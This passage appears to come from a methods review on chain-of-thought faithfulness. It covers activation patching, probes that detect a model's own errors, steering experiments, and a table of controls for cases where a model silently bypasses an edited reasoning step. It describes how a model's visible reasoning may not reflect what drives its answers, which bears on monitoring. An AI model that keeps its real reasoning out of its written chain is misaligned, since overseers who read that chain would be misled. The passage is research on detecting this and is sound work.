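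Late in the chain, a classifier that reads the model's internal states may be picking up what the model has just written. In *Why2Speak* (2026), such a classifier scored between 0.64 and 0.68 (chance is 0.5) through the first three quarters of the chain, while one that saw only text scored 0.631. At the end of the chain, the score for internal states rose to 0.976. Experimenters should take readings before the edited step, compare them with a text-only classifier, and force the model to answer at the same points.

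Replacing internal states gives stronger evidence than reading them. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used lookup puzzles with invented names, where changing any step leads to a known wrong answer. In one test, they changed a name in the model's written chain of thought. In the other, they left the text unchanged and replaced the internal states at that name with states from a run in which the model had written a different name.

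Qwen3-4B gave the predicted wrong answer 88.2% of the time after the text edit and 76.9% after the replacement. Placing the same states at a random position produced that answer 11.3% of the time. The gap between the text edit and the replacement was 20.2 points on two-step puzzles and 6.6 points on six-step ones.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its steps. But some of the difference may arise because they replaced states at only one layer at a time. Even when they replaced the states for the original fact in the prompt, the model gave the predicted answer only 83% of the time.

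This method could help explain why a writer ignores "3 × 12 = 38" in the text. The experimenter could leave "36" in place and replace the writer's internal states for it with those for "38". If the writer then answers 15, it was probably using that step and correcting the visible error. Each model needs states from its own runs, because another model's states generally won't fit its weights.

A null result is harder to interpret. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues replaced the internal states at a chain's tokens with states from a run without a chain, one layer at a time. They measured how much more this lowered the probability of the reference answer than replacing states at random positions outside the chain did. Qwen3-4B averaged zero on this measure for StrategyQA, even though it relied heavily on its steps in the lookup puzzles. StrategyQA's commonsense questions can often be answered without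 a chain, which may explain the difference.

But a result of zero doesn't prove that the model bypassed the chain, as Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out. Earlier layers may have already moved the chain's information to other tokens. In the lookup puzzles, replacing the states at a step had no effect from about layer 20 of 36 onward.

### Detecting an error and repairing it

The writer might also ignore an error because it has detected the error internally. Yuan and colleagues' classifier detected a model's own mistakes from its internal state at the end of each chain. They trained the classifier on 100 mathematics problems and tested it on 200 others. The score of 0.95 mentioned earlier was for Qwen 2.5 3B.

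The cross-validation score on the training problems varied between models, from 0.67 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 72B. The 3-billion-parameter model's self-reported confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong chains and 4.87 for correct ones.

The researchers compared correct and wrong chains for the same problem to check whether the classifier was only detecting hard problems. Qwen 2.5 3B's wrong chains had an average error score of 0.48, compared with 0.28 for its correct ones. Difficulty can't explain that difference, but only 18 problems had both kinds of chain. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model showed no significant difference on 14 problems.

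The four attempts to improve answers with this signal went as follows:

- **Shifting the internal states away from the error direction** raised accuracy by at most 4 points. The setting that achieved this in the 7-billion-parameter model lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points.
- **Choosing the chain with the lowest error score** out of 12 gave the smaller model 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer.
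- **Asking the model to revise chains** lowered accuracy by 3 points when it revised every chain. Revising only those known to be wrong raised it by 1 point.
- **Replacing states in wrong chains with states from correct ones** lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%. An equal blend of the two lowered it to zero.

The researchers conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. Subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47% in the last experiment, which doesn't quite fit that conclusion, though the gain is probably only about two problems. The damage from replacing states doesn't show that the signal has no causal role, because the replacement may have disrupted everything else the model was computing.

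Phan and colleagues could raise or lower recovery from inserted errors by shifting a model's internal states. They derived their direction from runs in which the model had recovered, whereas Yuan and colleagues derived theirs by comparing right and wrong chains. A signal that an error is present may differ from whatever helps a model repair it. In a transplant test, detecting the error in the writer's internal states would make repair more plausible, but the experimenter would still need to show that changing those states affects the answer.

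Classifiers for bypass itself have a similar limit. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that a classifier identified silent bypass in Gemma 2 9B with 79.4% accuracy, 12 points better than always guessing the more common category. But shifting the model's internal states along a single direction didn't change its behaviour in any of 726 bypass cases.

The judging model's labels also varied with its instructions. Among continuations that had not followed the error, it classed anywhere from 4.0% to 89.2% as silent bypass. Two people labelling 500 continuations agreed on 97.4% of them, so human labels are a safer basis for this distinction.

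### Matching explanations to measurements

The following checks apply when the writer ignores an error that the reader follows. The first four need only text and answers and take fairly little compute, so it makes sense to do them first.

| Other explanation for the gap | Measurement | Result that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's answers vary even without an edit | Repeat the unedited chains | The gap remains after subtracting each model's normal variation |
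| The reader reacts to unfamiliar text | Insert a harmless foreign step | The harmless step changes few of the reader's answers |
| The reader is weaker or follows any text | Add readers that match the writer's accuracy with and without a chain | The matched readers also follow the error, but they reject similar errors in other chains |
| The writer corrects the error in writing | Read its continuation and its reply | The writer keeps its answer without writing a correction |
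| The writer repairs the error from the rest of the chain | Hide the question from both models | The writer now follows the error |
| The missing value returns later | Resample until it stays absent | The writer still gives its original answer |
| The writer had settled on its answer before the edited step | Cut the chain before that step and force an answer | The writer can't yet give its original answer |
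| A cue in the prompt influenced the answer through the chain | Move the chain to a prompt without the cue | The chain doesn't make the cued answer more likely |

Hiding the question can rule out that the faulty step was repaired using the chain alone, but the writer may still have compared the step with the question. Replacing the step's internal states while leaving its text correct can help test whether it did.

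If the gap remains after these checks and the writer usually fails without a chain, the experimenter should remove possible cues one at a time from the prompt and the unedited part of the chain until the writer's answer changes.
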